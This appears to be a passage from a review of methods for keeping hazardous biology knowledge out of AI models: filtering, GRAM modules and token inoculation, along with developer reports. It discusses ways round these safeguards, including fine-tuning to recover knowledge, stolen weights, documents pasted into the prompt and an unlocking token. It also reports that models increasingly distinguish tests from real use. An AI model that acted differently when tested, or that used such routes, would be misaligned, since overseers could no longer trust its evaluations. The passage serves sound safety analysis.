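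The GRAM paper tested whether fine-tuning on about half a million tokens per subject would bring back the removed knowledge. That is far fewer than the 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*, and the paper expects a better-equipped attacker to recover some of the knowledge. Its main experiments don't put documents in the prompt. A model with its virology module switched off resembles a filtered model, so it could probably use a virology paper about as well. GRAM lets a provider control who gets the knowledge in the weights, but it doesn't solve the problem of supplied documents. Someone who steals the complete model gets every module, whereas a developer who publishes the weights can delete the sensitive modules first.

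In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) leave the knowledge in the weights and try to control when the model expresses it. In their method, token inoculation, they continue a model's pretraining on hazardous biology papers with a special token in front of each hazardous sentence. They then fine-tune the model to give the hazardous answer to a question when the token comes before the answer, and to refuse the same question when the token is absent. The provider leaves the token out when serving the public, so the model should refuse.

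Lee and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. On Qwen2.5-14B, their method lowered the WMDP-Bio score from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below chance because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. The average score on ordinary biology, virology and non-science questions fell only from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training the model on the refusals alone lowered the WMDP-Bio score to 1.9% but cut the ordinary score to 47.9%. Lee and colleagues argue that a model can refuse more precisely if it still has the knowledge it is supposed to withhold. They base this on a moderate correlation (0.54) across 24 training runs between how much hazardous knowledge a model kept and how selectively it refused.

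When the model had to write its own answers, it refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions but also 30.1% of ordinary virology questions. Typing the special token into a question slightly raised the refusal rate rather than unlocking the answers.

Token inoculation can't support the first claim, because it deliberately teaches the model the hazardous answers. Lee and colleagues assume that the provider keeps the weights and controls the token, and they exclude attackers who have the weights. Their benchmark questions also come without documents, so they don't test whether the model still refuses when a user pastes in a paper. It might if the refusal depends on the question, which would be an advantage over filtering.

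### How developers and official reports treat filtering

The developers that have described their filtering present it as one measure among several. OpenAI used filtering to improve the safety of gpt-oss, according to the model card quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). The company also ran worst-case tests on the model.

In an experiment described in August 2025, Anthropic used a classifier to find potentially harmful text in the pretraining data and trained models from scratch without it. This reduced the score on a test of harmful capabilities by a third in relative terms, and the company reported no other loss of ability. The reduction is useful but far from showing that the knowledge was gone. A member of Anthropic's safeguards staff has since written that the company did not consider filtering the right fit against chemical and biological weapons.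 He wrote that narrow filters had little effect and broad ones would have removed too much useful science, and he expected the approach to get weaker as models do more of their own research with tools. He did not publish the experiments supporting these claims, so outsiders can't tell how good the filters were or whether the tests resembled real misuse.

Anthropic's ASL-3 document focuses on attackers who need persistent guidance from a model, and states that protection is lower where a small amount of guidance would be enough. Filtering has a similar weakness, because some attackers may need only one retrieved page.

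The two international reports are relevant to filtering mainly for their findings on testing. Bengio and colleagues write that reliable testing before release has become harder, because models more often distinguish tests from real use. The Singapore Consensus warns that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst a model can do. For both reasons, it is risky to base a safety claim on a low test score, with or without documents in the prompt.

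Outsiders also have few ways to check what companies have filtered. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. Stella Biderman, who co-wrote the study, told Fortune that the large companies could certainly do this kind of work, "and who knows if they do it".
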